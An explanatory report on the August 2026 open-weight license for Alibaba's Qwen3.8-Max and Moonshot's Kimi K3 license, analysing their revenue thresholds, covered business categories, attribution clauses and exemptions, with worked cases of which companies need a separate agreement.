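# Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max license and its charge for large commercial service providers

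## What did Alibaba release, and what was reported about paying for it?

Qwen3.8-Max is a large language model from the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The company began selling access to it as an online service on August 3, 2026, and nine days later published a version that anyone may download, under a license Alibaba wrote itself. Most people and companies may use the model without further permission from Alibaba. Companies that sell access to AI models, or that sell AI assistants for coding and office work, need a separate license from Alibaba once the revenue of their whole corporate group passes $50 million in twelve months. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, had put a similar condition on its Kimi K3 model about two weeks before, with a threshold of $20 million. Between the two releases, Reuters reported that Alibaba planned to ask large users of its model for a share of their revenue.

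### Weights, tokens and hosts

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, even with conditions attached. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference, and it takes specialized computers and a lot of electricity. Companies that sell inference usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word, and they charge more for the tokens the model produces than for those the customer sends.

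The license sets out what others may do with the model's weights. Many open-weight models come with a standard permissive license, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and requires little more than a copyright notice. Suppose a cloud company, or host, downloads a model on those terms, runs it in its own data center and sells access by the token. One of its customers sends a million requests, each with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. Alibaba's launch price for Qwen3.8-Max outside China was $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to Zhang (2026) in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*. At those prices, the customer's bill would be $32,000. Alibaba receives that money when a customer buys from it directly. When a customer buys from the host at the same price, the host keeps what is left after its own costs, and the developer,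 which paid for the training, gets nothing from the sale.

Hosts can start offering a model soon after its weights are released. On July 27, the day Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, the programmer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens in and $15 per million out. Few American businesses buy through such marketplaces, but the share is growing. Fortune (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that, among Ramp's business customers that spend on AI, 4.5% paid a platform of this kind in January 2026 and 6.1% did in July.

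By then, Chinese developers usually released their models under permissive licenses. Brand and Lambert (2026), who track model licenses in their newsletter Interconnects, trace this practice to DeepSeek, which replaced its custom license with MIT when it released its R1 model. Many other Chinese developers adopted MIT or Apache 2.0 during 2025. By September 2026, Brand and Lambert saw the developers of the strongest Chinese models moving away from permissive licenses, and they gave Kimi K3 as their example.

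### The sequence of releases and reports

Moonshot published the Kimi K3 weights on July 27, 2026. Willison, who quotes the new license, points out that it requires large businesses selling the model as a service to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that the company no longer calls it a modified MIT license. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, confirms the release date but describes the license as modified MIT, which was true of the previous Kimi model.

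A week later, on Monday, August 3, Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max, put it on sale through its cloud platform and said it would release the weights the following week. (*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates the launch to August 2, perhaps because of the time difference. Zhang's same-day report also gives August 3.) The announcement did not include terms for using the weights.

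Reuters reported that Alibaba planned to ask major users of the model for a share of the revenue they made from it. It cited two people familiar with the plans, whom it did not name because the plans were not public. They said the measure would resemble Moonshot's and would arrive the week after the report. Talks were still going on, and neither source could give the percentage Alibaba wanted, although one said Moonshot's was up to 30%. 凤凰网 carried the story in Chinese as *跟进Kimi K3分成模式，消息称阿里巴巴拟向开源模型大客户收费* (2026), time-stamped 9:47 a.m. on August 7 in Beijing, which was still the evening of August 6 in New York. The full English text is available in Deccan Chronicle as *Alibaba Plans To Charge Big Users of Its Next Open-Source AI Model*.

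Until then, according to the Reuters story, developers paid to use Qwen models on Alibaba's own cloud, but most of the models with downloadable weights were free to run in a customer's own data center. Reuters calls these models open source, using the term for any model with downloadable weights, which is a looser definition than many software developers use.

The Reuters report relied on two anonymous sources, and later documents support the points in it that can be checked. The weights came out the next week, and their license had a clause like Moonshot's. But the license does not mention a revenue share, so the evidence that Alibaba intended to ask for one is still only the word of those two people, who spoke while the company was deciding. Reuters also described the threshold in the Kimi K3 license imprecisely. It wrote of anyone who offers the model as a service and generates more than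 $20 million in annual sales, which a reader could easily take to mean sales of the model. The clause that Willison quotes counts the combined revenue of the company and its affiliates.

The weights appeared on Hugging Face and ModelScope, two sites where developers share models, on August 12, according to the Qwen team's dated list of releases. On August 14, the team added a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. According to the technology news site eWeek (2026), this model has an ordinary Apache 2.0 license, which lets a host of any size sell access to it without a separate agreement.

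The August releases were only partly a case of Alibaba charging for something it used to give away. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba had withheld the weights of its Max models since the line began in January 2025 and had published only smaller models. Outside hosts could not download Qwen3.7-Max on any terms. The August license gave them access to a Max model for the first time, with a condition for the largest sellers. The small model remained as free as before.

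TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026) reported an updated version of Qwen3.8-Max on September 2, with further training for coding and office work. *Alibaba updates Qwen3.8 Max as Chinese AI rivals target workplace tools* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes it as a new release on Alibaba's cloud and mentions no new weights to download. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba launched a successor on November 16 and kept its weights closed, so the August license does not cover Alibaba's current flagship. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max did at launch. A host that sells the older model therefore has to compete with a newer, cheaper one that it cannot download.

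### What the download contains, and who can run it

Qwen3.8-Max is Alibaba's paid service, and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B is the download. The "2.4T" and "A95B" mean that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), of which 95 billion are active for any one token.

The gap between those two figures comes from a design called a mixture of experts. According to the Qwen team, each mixture-of-experts layer has 512 small sub-networks, called experts. The layer selects ten of them for each token, and one more always runs. The model therefore uses about 4% of its parameters on a given token, which reduces computation. It saves much less memory, because the next token may use different experts and a host has to keep all 2.4 trillion parameters loaded.

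Kimi K3 offers a rough guide to the hardware needed to host Qwen. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files total 1.56 terabytes by Willison's account, a little over half a byte per parameter. At the same ratio, Qwen's 2.4 trillion parameters would take up about 1.3 terabytes. An Nvidia H200, a common data-center chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a host would need ten of them just to load the model, not counting memory for the text that customers send. Less compact storage would require more chips. The host would also need enough paying traffic to keep the machines busy.

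Few teams can manage that, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* predicts that developers will benefit mainly through competition among hosts. Customers may go to a host for its price, or for privacy if they find one that keeps no data. The model's Hugging Face page shows 978 downloads in a month, which is very few for a well-known model, but downloads are a poor measure of use because a host can download the weights once and serve thousands of customers. Most people who use Qwen3.8-Max will reach it through Alibaba or another company's servers, so a clause that binds only sellers and exempts companies' internal use can affect a large part of the model's use.

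A host can also offer somewhat fewer features than Alibaba does. Alibaba's paid service accepts images and video, while the download handles only text. The service also includes official built-in tools, which a host would have to replace with its own. By default, the service accepts a million tokens at once and the download accepts 262,144. Qwen lists the download's limit as extensible to just over a million, so the difference is in the default setting, although DeepLearning.AI describes the million-token window as missing from the download.

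In thinking mode, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Customers of the paid service can switch this off for simple requests, but users of the download can only choose among three levels of effort, so somebody has to pay to compute reasoning tokens for every answer. This matters because Qwen3.8-Max is wordy. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the service through its evaluations, the average task cost $1.13, against $0.86 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, even though Alibaba's price per token was well below Moonshot's. Kimi K3 also scored slightly higher, 60 to 58. A host deciding whether to negotiate with Alibaba therefore had a strong alternative from the start, though Kimi K3's license had a similar clause.

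The smaller alternative, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 52 on the same index, keeps its image input and the option to turn thinking off, and can run on consumer hardware. Providers can use the smaller model without a separate license for work that does not need the larger one.

### An agreement, with any payment inside it

News coverage has tended to confuse needing a separate license with having to pay a set charge. eWeek, for example, correctly reports that businesses above the threshold must obtain a separate license, but later concludes that any truly successful enterprise "eventually pays a toll." The license contains no percentage, fee or price per token, and neither does Moonshot's. A large provider must reach an agreement with the developer, and the two sides would set any payment in that agreement. The revenue share in the Reuters report is something Alibaba planned to ask for in its negotiations.

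The difference matters for a company above the threshold. It has no permission to sell the model as a service without an agreement, even if it is willing to pay and Alibaba would have charged very little. The agreement determines what the company owes, which may be a percentage of its sales or, in principle, nothing.

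## What do the Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 licenses say?

Alibaba and Moonshot both started from the permissive MIT license and added conditions for large companies. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, gives the most detailed account of the Qwen3.8-Max License. Moonshot's Kimi K3 License and the Community License 1.0, which Alibaba's model team, Qwen, attached to a preview model on August 26, help to interpret the Qwen3.8-Max License. The Community License covers the same two kinds of business, and its definitions match Huxiu's description, including the example products, so Alibaba probably reused them with little change.

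### The free grant

*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes Alibaba's license as similar to the MIT license, with extra duties for large users. The MIT license gives users broad permission, but they cannot hold the developer liable if something goes wrong.

The Kimi K3 License adapts the MIT License's wording to a model. MIT covers software and its documentation, and lawyers could dispute whether a model's weights, the trillions of numbers it learned in training, are software. Moonshot avoids this dispute by defining "the Software" to include the weights, the configuration files and the code for training and inference. It then grants the usual MIT rights and adds the right to run, deploy and fine-tune the model (train it further on new data). Qwen's Community License has a similar list of rights, which explicitly includes hosting.

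A company that meets none of the special conditions can therefore sell access to the model without sharing revenue with the developer or notifying it. It can also pass the files on, but the conditions still apply to whoever receives them. Moonshot makes every right it grants, including the right to sublicense, subject to the same conditions, so a large cloud company can't avoid them by getting the files from a small firm that downloaded them properly. Fine-tuning the model first doesn't avoid the clause on separate agreements, because that clause also covers derivative works. Neither license defines "derivative works", so it is unclear whether the term includes a small model that someone trained on K3's answers.

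K3's warranty disclaimer is broader than the one in the MIT license. Moonshot offers no warranty for the model or its output, and specifically none that either is free of infringement. If a copyright owner sued a host over K3's output, the host would have to defend itself, unless it had negotiated better terms in its own agreement.

### Model as a Service

Moonshot's condition applies to companies with a "Model as a Service" business, meaning they give third parties access to a language model's inference or fine-tuning, with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data." The usual example is an API, through which a customer's program sends prompts and receives answers. The customer writes the prompts, chooses the settings and may upload examples for fine-tuning. "Parameters" probably means settings such as a limit on answer length, rather than the learned numbers inside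 the model, which customers of a hosted model do not normally control.

The definition covers access to any language model, so a company that has never used K3 still runs a Model as a Service business if it sells access to someone else's model in this way.

Qwen uses nearly the same definition in its Community License. Both companies exclude businesses that only relay requests to models hosted by others. For example, the definition doesn't cover a marketplace that passes a customer's prompt to one of several hosts and keeps a commission, but it does cover the host that runs the model.

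Moonshot also excludes products for end users in which the model is "solely embedded within specific features or harnesses." A harness is the program around a model that gives it tools and tasks, and most coding assistants have one. A company can sell a coding assistant built on K3 without becoming a Model as a Service business, as long as its users reach the model only through the assistant. A company that also gave customers an API key for the underlying model would lose the exclusion, because the model would no longer be "solely" embedded in the product.

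### AI Work Assistant

The Qwen3.8-Max License treats coding assistants differently, under a second category called "AI Work Assistant." According to Huxiu, this category mainly covers productivity products for coding and office work. Alibaba's own examples are Qoder, its coding platform, and QwenWork, its platform for office tasks. Huxiu takes this as a sign that Alibaba accepts most applications of its flagship model but does not want to supply it for free to a direct competitor of Qoder.

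Qwen's Community License has the full definition of an AI Work Assistant, with the same two examples. It must be an independent product designed primarily for AI-assisted coding or office productivity. The definition excludes single-purpose tools, such as a translation tool, and assistants for other fields, such as the shopping assistant on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. It also excludes assistants that are only a feature of a product with a different main purpose. According to Huxiu, the Qwen3.8-Max License also excludes translation and shopping.

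The last exclusion can be hard to apply. If a company adds a writing assistant to a word processor it already sells, the assistant is probably exempt, but this depends partly on how the phrase "AI-assisted coding or office productivity" is read. If "AI-assisted" applies to both coding and office productivity, an ordinary word processor has a different main purpose, and its assistant is exempt. If it applies only to coding, the assistant might not qualify, because the word processor's main purpose is office work. The company could also argue that a built-in assistant is not an independent product. A separate app that drafts documents, builds spreadsheets and answers email would not be exempt.

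A literal reader could count every general chatbot as Model as a Service, because users write their own prompts and the Community License lacks Moonshot's exclusion for end-user products. But that reading would also cover the Taobao shopping assistant, whose users write their own questions, even though Alibaba excluded shopping assistants from the other category. It makes more sense to read Model as a Service as selling access to the model itself, but a company with a large chatbot would be wise to get that confirmed in writing.

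### The revenue that counts

Huxiu reports that the thresholds of $50 million for Qwen3.8-Max and $20 million for Kimi K3 apply to the whole group's revenue over any 12 consecutive months. That includes income from groceries or advertising as well as from AI.

Some summaries of this condition are wrong or incomplete. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* says it applies to services and coding assistants "built on Qwen3.8-Max with revenue over $50 million annually," which seems to mean the product's revenue. Vercel, a cloud company, tells its customers that model providers earning more than $50 million need a commercial license, which correctly refers to the company's revenue but omits coding and office assistants. eWeek and the news site Forkast both write of "aggregate revenue" and name both kinds of business, as Huxiu does. Moonshot had used the same phrase two weeks earlier and specified that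 it included affiliates, so the threshold is unlikely to refer to the revenue of a single product.

The 12 months need not match a calendar or financial year. For example, a host might earn $15 million in the first half of 2026, $27 million in the second half, $28 million in the first half of 2027 and $18 million in the second. Its revenue would be below the threshold in both calendar years, at $42 million and $46 million, but it would need a separate license because it earned $55 million from July 2026 to June 2027. A fast-growing company therefore has to add up its last 12 months of revenue every month to know whether it has crossed the threshold. If revenue later falls, nothing in the Kimi K3 License releases the company from the requirement, since the license refers to any 12 months, not the most recent 12.

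Neither the K3 License nor the Community License defines "affiliate". Contracts often define it by control, such as ownership of more than half of the voting shares. Without a definition, a startup in which a cloud group holds 30% cannot be sure whether the group's billions count as its own. If a large group buys a small host outright, however, the host becomes an affiliate by any ordinary meaning of the word and can immediately lose its exemption.

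Moonshot requires the agreement before any commercial use and provides no transition period. On a strict reading, a host that crosses the threshold while serving customers would have to stop until it signed.

### Attribution

Moonshot requires a commercial product or service that uses Kimi K3 to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently in its user interface if that product or service alone has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Alibaba set the same two thresholds for Qwen3.8-Max, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

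The K3 License sets two different revenue thresholds of $20 million. For attribution, the threshold is one product's revenue in a month, which comes to $240 million over a year. For the separate agreement, it is the whole group's revenue over 12 months, or about $1.7 million a month. A host will normally reach the agreement threshold long before it has a product large enough for the attribution clause.

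The products most likely to need the label are therefore popular consumer apps from companies that do not sell access to models. A free photo app with 150 million monthly users could run on K3 without an agreement if it showed the name. Attribution makes less sense for an API, which has no screen, and neither Moonshot nor Qwen explains what an API seller should do.

### Internal use and certified partners

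Companies that use Qwen3.8-Max only internally do not need a separate license, Huxiu reports, and Moonshot has the same exemption for K3. The Kimi K3 License defines internal use narrowly, as use that does not make the model, its underlying capabilities or its outputs available to third parties. The definition in Qwen's Community License is almost identical.

A bank whose analysts use K3 to summarize reports for one another clearly qualifies. The answer is less clear when engineers use K3 to write code that their company ships to customers, or when a sales team emails clients a proposal that K3 drafted. In both cases third parties receive the model's output, so on a literal reading the use is no longer internal.

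Most companies can ignore this because they run neither kind of business and so do not need the exemption. It matters to a large cloud company whose own staff want to use the model. The definition includes outputs without any qualification, so a careful legal department would not rely on Moonshot's restraint, even though the clause as a whole is plainly about selling AI and Moonshot would gain little from pursuing the company over its employees' emails.

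Moonshot also exempts use of K3 through its own products or through "certified inference partners." A large company that buys access this way does not need a separate agreement or have to display the model's name, which gives some customers a reason to choose a certified host over a cheaper one. The license does not specify how a host becomes certified, but it is probably through the separate agreement. Qwen's Community License has no such exemption. Its exemption for internal use removes the need for a separate license but not the attribution requirement, though this will rarely matter because few internal tools will have 100 million users.

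| | Qwen3.8-Max License | Kimi K3 License | Qwen Community License 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Businesses that may need a separate license** | Model as a Service; AI Work Assistant | Model as a Service | Model as a Service; AI Work Assistant |
| **Revenue threshold** | Over $50 million in any consecutive 12 months | Over $20 million in any consecutive 12 months | None |
| **Whose revenue counts** | Licensee and affiliates | Licensee and affiliates | Not applicable |
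| **Attribution** | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue | Same | Same |
| **Exemptions** | Internal use | Internal use; use through Moonshot's products or certified partners | Internal use |

### What the texts leave to negotiation

The Kimi K3 License requires a large host to reach an agreement with Moonshot but specifies almost nothing about that agreement. It has no pricing formula. Moonshot has not committed to treating similar companies alike and is not obliged to sign with a direct competitor. The license gives companies that want to start the process only an email address for questions.

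The Kimi K3 license also sets no deadline for Moonshot's answer. A host that applies and hears nothing for three months still has no permission, and the license includes no fallback rate it could pay in the meantime. This puts the host in a weak position, especially since an AI model can lose much of its commercial value within a few months of release.

Moonshot also has few ways to check compliance. It has no right to audit a company's books, and companies do not have to report their revenue or tell Moonshot when they start hosting the model. Listed companies publish their accounts, but for a private company near the threshold, Moonshot would have to rely on press reports or the company's own word. The separate agreement could require reporting, but only from companies that had already come forward.

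Qwen's Community License has the same gaps, and Huxiu reports no price, deadline or audit right in the Qwen3.8-Max License. Neither Moonshot nor Qwen reserves a right to change the terms, which is some reassurance for companies below the threshold.

### How Kimi K3 departs from Kimi K2

Moonshot's terms for its previous models were much simpler. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covers Kimi K2, adds one sentence to the MIT text, which Moonshot introduced as its "only modification." It required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2." Willison's *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* quotes the same sentence from the license for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, with only the model's name changed.

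A cloud company with billions in revenue could therefore sell access to K2 without asking anyone, and Moonshot required at most that it display a label. Six months after K2.5, the K3 License required the same company to sign a separate agreement before selling access to K3. Moonshot added this requirement to the attribution clause, which it kept with both of its figures.

K3's terms are milder than K2's in one respect, because products that access the model through Moonshot or a certified partner don't have to show the name. K2's license required every large enough product to show it, wherever its maker got the model. The K3 License applies only to K3, so hosts can go on selling K2 and K2.5 under the older terms.

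### Conditions on a product and conditions on a company

Whether a company must display the name depends on the product that uses the model, but its need for a separate license agreement depends on everything the group does.

Huxiu illustrates the second principle with two companies. A startup that earns $19 million a year, all of it from selling access to models, can host K3 freely. A cloud company with $10 billion in revenue that has just begun to offer K3 may need an agreement at once, even if K3 has brought in almost nothing. Huxiu also compares the new licenses with Unreal Engine, software for making video games that is free until a game's revenue passes a threshold, after which the engine's owner takes a share. The new licenses similarly charge only successful users, but Unreal's threshold, as Huxiu describes it, counts the revenue of the game, while Alibaba and Moonshot count the revenue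 of the whole group.

Both kinds of condition appear in other licenses. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT*, an earlier license for Qwen models, had a condition based only on the product. It required a company to request a license if its product or service had more than 100 million monthly users. The license for Devstral 2, a coding model from the French developer Mistral, has a clause, quoted by Willison, that withdraws all rights from any company whose worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the previous month, whatever its business. A supermarket chain of that size could not rely on this license to run Devstral 2, but under the Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 licenses it could use those models in its shopping app without an agreement.

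Moonshot's clause lies between these two. A group that runs a Model as a Service business and exceeds the threshold needs an agreement "before using the Software or its derivative works for any commercial purpose," which covers much more than selling access to K3.

Suppose a group with $300 million in revenue has a small cloud division and a travel-booking app. The cloud division sells access to another developer's model. The app's team wants to download K3 and use it to answer travelers' questions. The app is not Model as a Service, because the model is embedded in one feature of a product for end users. But that exclusion only determines which businesses trigger the clause, and the cloud division has already triggered it. The app's use of K3 is commercial, and it is not internal because travelers see the output. As the clause is worded, the team needs an agreement with Moonshot. A rival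 travel company without a cloud division could build the same feature without an agreement, whatever its revenue.

The group's lawyers might reply that Moonshot wrote the clause for companies that resell its model, and that "any commercial purpose" should be read in that light. The definition of Model as a Service, with its careful exclusions, gives them some support. However, the next clause in the Kimi K3 License, on attribution, applies only to products for which the company uses the model. Moonshot evidently knew how to tie a condition to a product and chose not to do so for the agreement. The exemptions also support a broader reading. If the clause covered only the sale of access to K3, a company would hardly need an exemption for internal use, which doesn't involve selling access to third parties.

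The literal reading is therefore stronger. But the travel team can simply avoid the problem by buying access to K3 from Moonshot or a certified partner instead of downloading it.

Qwen's Community License is structured the same way, so a group with either kind of business needs a separate license before any commercial use. The second category makes this requirement broader. For example, a software group that sells a coding assistant running entirely on another developer's model needs Alibaba's permission before it puts the preview model into a translation tool. The exclusion for translation tools does not exempt the group, because its coding assistant already brings it under the clause.

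The Qwen3.8-Max License very likely refers to any commercial purpose too, but the evidence is less direct. Huxiu explains which companies need the separate license but not which uses they must postpone until they have it. The difference it identifies between this license and the Community License is the revenue threshold. The Kimi K3 License came out two weeks before the Qwen3.8-Max License and the Community License two weeks after, and both refer to any commercial purpose.

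### The Community License drops the threshold

On August 26, two weeks after publishing the flagship's weights, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next under the Qwen Community License 1.0. Huxiu describes the model as an experimental preview of Qwen4's design. A Hugging Face user pasted the license text into the model's discussion page, under a question about why the model was not licensed under Apache 2.0.

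The most important change is the removal of the $50 million threshold. Any company that runs a Model as a Service or AI Work Assistant business, or has an affiliate that does, needs a separate license from Qwen before using the model commercially. This includes a two-person startup with a coding assistant and a few hundred dollars in monthly sales. Large companies in other lines of business are no worse off than under the Qwen3.8-Max License, and internal use remains exempt.

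A small host with $5 million in revenue can sell access to Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship without permission, but it needs permission to sell access to the experimental preview. Qwen3.8-27B, from the same generation, has an Apache 2.0 license, so hosts don't need permission to sell access to it. Within two weeks Alibaba had published three Qwen3.8 models under three different licenses, so readers can tell very little about a model's terms from the series name. Qwen's page for the series on the code-sharing site GitHub doesn't list the terms and refers readers to the license file released with each model's weights.

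Converted copies make mistakes about the license terms more likely. On August 31 the chipmaker NVIDIA published a compressed version of the preview model. Its page, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-NVFP4* (2026), describes the model as ready for commercial use and names NVIDIA's own Open Model License as the governing terms, then lists the Qwen Community License as additional information. A startup that read only the first lines could easily conclude that it was free to sell access. But Qwen's terms also cover derivative works and require every copy to carry the permission notice, so compressing the model does not remove the need for a separate license.

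Alibaba seems to have drafted the Community License for repeated use. It has a version number, and its attribution clause refers to the "respective model name" rather than a specific model, whereas the Qwen3.8-Max License is named after a single release. If Alibaba applies the Community License to more models, the $50 million threshold will have been an exception for one flagship model, and small sellers of AI services will have to ask permission much more often.

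### Later models

Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, so for now outside hosts can run an Alibaba Max model only under the Qwen3.8-Max License.

Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro has its own license file, which a host has to check before assuming that K3's terms apply. Moonshot's earlier licenses are not a reliable guide, because it carried K2's terms over to K2.5 almost word for word, then replaced them for K3.

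## Which companies need a separate agreement?

A company that wants to download Qwen3.8-Max or Kimi K3 can work through five questions in order. The first four determine whether it needs a separate agreement, and the fifth whether it has to display the model's name.

1. Does the company or any affiliate run a covered business? Both licenses cover Model as a Service, roughly the sale of access to a language model through an API. Alibaba's also covers AI Work Assistants, which are independent products for coding or office work. A group with no covered business needs no agreement.
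2. Has the whole group's revenue exceeded $20 million (Kimi K3) or $50 million (Qwen3.8-Max) in any 12 consecutive months? If not, it needs no agreement.
3. Is the planned use commercial? A purely academic experiment, for example, needs no agreement.
4. Does an exemption apply? Both licenses exempt internal use, and Moonshot also exempts access through its own products or a certified partner. Without an exemption, the company needs an agreement before it starts.
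5. Does the product that uses the model have more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue? If so, it has to show the model's name, even if the company needs no agreement.

The first two answers are the same for every project in a group. The other three can differ from one project to the next.

### Nine worked cases

The companies in this table are imaginary. Each downloads the weights, and only the subsidiary in the last row has affiliates. The quoted words come from the Kimi K3 License. The Qwen3.8-Max results follow Huxiu's description of the Qwen3.8-Max license, except for the router result, which follows Qwen's Community License as the closest guide.

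| Company | Agreement for Kimi K3? | License for Qwen3.8-Max? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with $19 million in revenue, all from model access | No | No | Revenue is below both thresholds |
| Startup host with $30 million | Yes | No | Revenue "exceeds 20 million US dollars" but not 50 million |
| Cloud giant with its first dollar of sales from the model | Yes | Yes | "Aggregate revenue" covers the whole group |
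| Coding assistant with $60 million | No | Yes | Moonshot excludes models "solely embedded" in a product; Alibaba covers AI Work Assistants |
| Bank using the model only for its staff | No | No | No covered business, and internal use is exempt |
| Translation tool with $80 million | No | No | Moonshot excludes end-user products; Alibaba excludes translation tools |
| Online shop's chatbot, in a shop with $2 billion | No | No | Moonshot excludes end-user products; Alibaba excludes shopping assistants |
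| Router with $100 million | No | Probably not | "Mere relaying of requests to models hosted by others" |
| Hosting subsidiary with $1 million, in a $3 billion group | Yes | Yes | Affiliates' revenue counts |

Which license is stricter depends on the company. The $30 million host needs an agreement only for K3, because Moonshot's threshold is lower. The coding assistant needs one only for Qwen3.8-Max, and would not need one under Moonshot's terms even at $6 billion.

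The M3 license from MiniMax, another Chinese developer, instead counts a product's own revenue, according to Huxiu. Its threshold is also $20 million, but the hosting subsidiary would fall well below it with $1 million in sales from the model.

The large cloud company needs its agreement before the first sale, and a free launch period might not postpone that requirement. Moonshot does not define "commercial purpose," which could mean only uses that somebody pays for, or could also include a free trial meant to attract paying customers. The broader reading is stronger, because the clause refers to the purpose of the use and not its price. NVIDIA offers K3 to developers as a trial service. On the broader reading, a company that size would need an agreement or an exemption if it also runs a Model as a Service business, and NVIDIA may well have one. Its page lists K3's license as "Modified MIT,"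 a name Moonshot has dropped, so a developer who relied on that label could miss the new clause.

A router falls outside the definition only if it just relays requests. Vercel offers the downloadable Qwen model through its AI Gateway and promises zero data retention "on a per-provider basis," which suggests that other companies run the model. If a router started running its own copy at busy times, it would be a host for those requests, and all its revenue would count toward the threshold.

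A company's revenue depends partly on how it is accounted for. Suppose a router's customers spend $100 million a year and it keeps 5%. Its revenue is $100 million if it counts as the seller and $5 million if it counts as an agent for the hosts. The Kimi K3 License doesn't define revenue, so the figure in the company's accounts is the natural one to use. For a group of companies, consolidated accounts leave out sales between affiliates, while adding up each company's revenue would count some money twice. Moonshot's words "in total" could support adding up the revenues, but the consolidated figure is a better measure of what the group earns.

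The shop needs no agreement, but it may have to display the model's name. This depends on whether the "product or service" in the attribution clause is the chatbot or the shop. The free chatbot earns nothing, so revenue would not require the shop to display the name. If the clause refers to the shop, its revenue of about $167 million a month is enough to require it. This reading seems stronger, since the chatbot is part of the shop's service and customers do not buy it separately.

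### Where real companies fall

SiliconFlow, which Huxiu describes as China's largest independent token supplier, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, according to its listing prospectus. Its revenue would have to grow to 2.6 times that amount to reach Moonshot's threshold and 6.5 times to reach Alibaba's. If its revenue doubled every year, it would cross Moonshot's threshold in 2027 and Alibaba's in 2028. Huxiu concludes that within China the thresholds currently affect only bigger platforms, such as ByteDance's Volcano Engine, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu's AI cloud.

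The blog Interconnected calls Moonshot's threshold "comically low" and argues that almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it. This is a fair description of the American cloud market. DigitalOcean, which is small beside Amazon or Microsoft, reported revenue of about $780 million for 2024, which is 39 times Moonshot's threshold and more than 15 times Alibaba's. An independent host like SiliconFlow has no such cloud business, so its revenue could grow considerably before reaching the same threshold.

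Anysphere, the developer of the coding assistant Cursor, announced in November 2025 that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion. Annualized revenue is projected from recent sales, so Anysphere had not necessarily earned that much over a full year. But $1 billion a year is about $83 million a month, and one month at that rate is enough to pass both thresholds.

Cursor would therefore need a license from Alibaba to build on the Qwen download. It could build on K3 without an agreement if its users reached the model only through the assistant and no affiliate ran a Model as a Service business. But it would have to show the name "Kimi K3" because its monthly revenue is above $20 million. The example is realistic, since Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2.

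Fortune also reports that the delivery company DoorDash gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6. DoorDash far exceeds both thresholds, but it could move that work to K3 or Qwen3.8-Max without a separate agreement as long as no company in its group runs a covered business.

### How much control is "meaningful"?

A customer who buys API access clearly controls the inputs, while one who can only press a "summarize" button controls almost nothing. Many products fall between these two cases. For example, a company with $40 million in revenue might let other businesses build customer-support bots on K3. Those businesses would write the bot's standing instructions, upload their own documents and choose its tone.

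Moonshot might call this Model as a Service, because control over any one of "the inputs, parameters, or training data" is enough under its definition. The company could answer that it sells a finished product with the model embedded in a harness. The better test is probably whether customers can put the model to uses the company did not build. If they can write any instructions they like and call the bot from their own software, they effectively have an API. If the bot only answers support questions in the company's own chat window, the exclusion for end-user products fits better.

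Renting out computers can also count as Model as a Service. If a cloud company installs K3 for a customer and provides a web address for sending prompts, it is giving access to inference. If it rents out only bare machines, it gives nobody access to a model, and the customer who downloads and runs K3 has to comply with the license. Qwen's Community License lists "a hosted endpoint" as an example, alongside an API. Moonshot's license mentions only an API, but as an example, so the result should be the same.

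A company with a borderline product can email Moonshot or Qwen for a written answer, which would be safer to rely on than its own interpretation of the definition. Developers sometimes explain their terms in public. According to Huxiu, MiniMax used an official Q&A and a discussion page on Hugging Face to explain why the license for its H3 video model excludes certain countries.

### What is "primarily designed" for coding or office work?

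The phrase could refer to what a product's maker intended or to how customers use the product. "Designed" points to the maker's intention, which features, pricing and advertising would show. If the maker of a general chatbot found that 60% of its conversations were about code, that alone should not make the chatbot an AI Work Assistant.

Alibaba's own products give this reading some support. The definition lists Qoder and QwenWork as examples but omits Qwen Studio, which Qwen presents as "an AI assistant for everyone," even though Qwen Studio also has tools for research and web development. This is only weak evidence, because a list of examples need not be complete.

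Assistants for particular professions are harder to classify. The Community License excludes assistants for fields other than coding or office work. A tool that drafts contracts for lawyers serves such a field, but drafting documents is also office work, and Qwen uses the word "productivity" broadly. CoWorkBench, Qwen's in-house test of long tasks, covers computer science, finance, law, medicine and "other productivity domains." eWeek summarizes the exclusion in the Qwen3.8-Max License as one for "non-productivity" tools, which would be less helpful to a company offering a legal assistant. The exclusion fits best when the product is built around legal research and case files, and would fit poorly if it were a general drafting tool with a sales page for law firms.

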